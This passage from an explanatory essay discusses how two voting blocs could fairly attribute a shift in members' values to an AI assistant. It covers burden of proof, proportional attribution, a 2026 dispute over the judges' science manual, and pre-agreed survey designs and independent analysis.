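With evidence this uncertain, the outcome could depend almost entirely on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the growth bloc's new values count unless the other bloc shows that AI probably caused at least half the change. The main estimate is 37.5%, so the new values would count. If the growth bloc instead had to show that AI probably caused less than a quarter of the change, they would not count under the same estimate.

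The choice should depend partly on which mistake is worse and how easily each can be undone. A new weight for a farm subsidy can be changed back next year, but flooding a valley can't be undone. It would also be unfair to make either bloc prove what was in the logs, because the developer has them. If the developer promised to keep logs that are now missing, it would be reasonable to assume the worst about them.

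A threshold also creates an all-or-nothing outcome. Green and colleagues report critics' objection that, under the doubling rule, a company whose product slightly more than doubles a risk may have to pay for every case, while a company just below the line pays for none. Judge Richard Posner has advocated damages in proportion to the probability of causation, though courts had not adopted this for toxic substances by 2011. Removing the estimated AI share is the blocs' version of proportional damages. It avoids an abrupt change at 50%, but it gives the blocs a reason to dispute every percentage point of the estimate.

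Each side would argue for the assumptions that suit it. The growth bloc will say that users were already drifting faster, which cuts the share of the shift attributed to AI to 22.5%. The conservation bloc will say that the assistant's arguments spread to non-users, which raises it to 67%. Both arguments are reasonable, so neither side needs to lie. The developer may favour a small share to protect its reputation.

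Even a reference work meant to be neutral can become part of a dispute. The latest edition of the judges' manual, released in 2025, was the first to include a chapter on climate science. On 29 January 2026, more than two dozen Republican attorneys general demanded the chapter's withdrawal, and about a week later the judiciary's research office removed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Cuts Climate Part of Science Manual After Backlash* (2026). Scientific American's *National Academy of Sciences pulls climate chapter from judges' manual* reports that the Academy, which helps produce the manual, also pulled the chapter. In a statement quoted in Eos' *Climate science has no place in scientific reference manual for judges*, the Academy said that its review concerned how the chapter was produced, not whether climate science was valid. Whoever is right about the chapter, the blocs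 should expect the losing side to attack the procedure, so they should agree on it before anyone knows the result.

### What to agree beforehand

The most useful preparation is a baseline survey, preferably repeated several times before the assistant arrives. It should go to the same people each time and record their names confidentially. Once it is clear who took up the assistant, an analyst can check whether those people's views were already drifting faster than everyone else's. One pair of early surveys would not be enough, because in a bloc of 1,000 chance could easily produce a 3-point difference in drift. The surveys should also cover several issues and include some questions that the assistant is unlikely to affect.

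Delayed access addresses spillover if the blocs compare whole districts and draw lots for the order in which they get access. In the Chinese study, Jun and Lee used the provinces that adopted the curriculum last as the comparison group for those that adopted it earlier. The timing was not random, because provinces switched only once they had trained teachers and prepared materials. A lottery would remove that doubt about timing. But the comparison group consisted of students from only six provinces, which helps explain why the interval ran from 0 to 41%. The blocs would have the same problem if they compared only two or three large districts.

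The blocs also need an independent analyst with access to the logs, whom both pay and neither can dismiss alone. Before the rollout, the analyst should publish a plan that states the main comparison, how to handle people who move in or out, and which alternative assumptions to report. The growth bloc may want to allow for faster drift among users, and the conservation bloc for spillover, but each must say so before seeing which assumption helps it.

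The agreement should also cover inconclusive results, since they will be common. The blocs could apply half of the measured change straight away, moving the weight on growth from 40% to 46%, and decide on the rest after a third survey a year later. That way they act on only half of a shift that turns out to be temporary, though members wait a year for the other 6 points if it lasts. During that year, the districts still waiting for the assistant would show how much of the shift appears without it.
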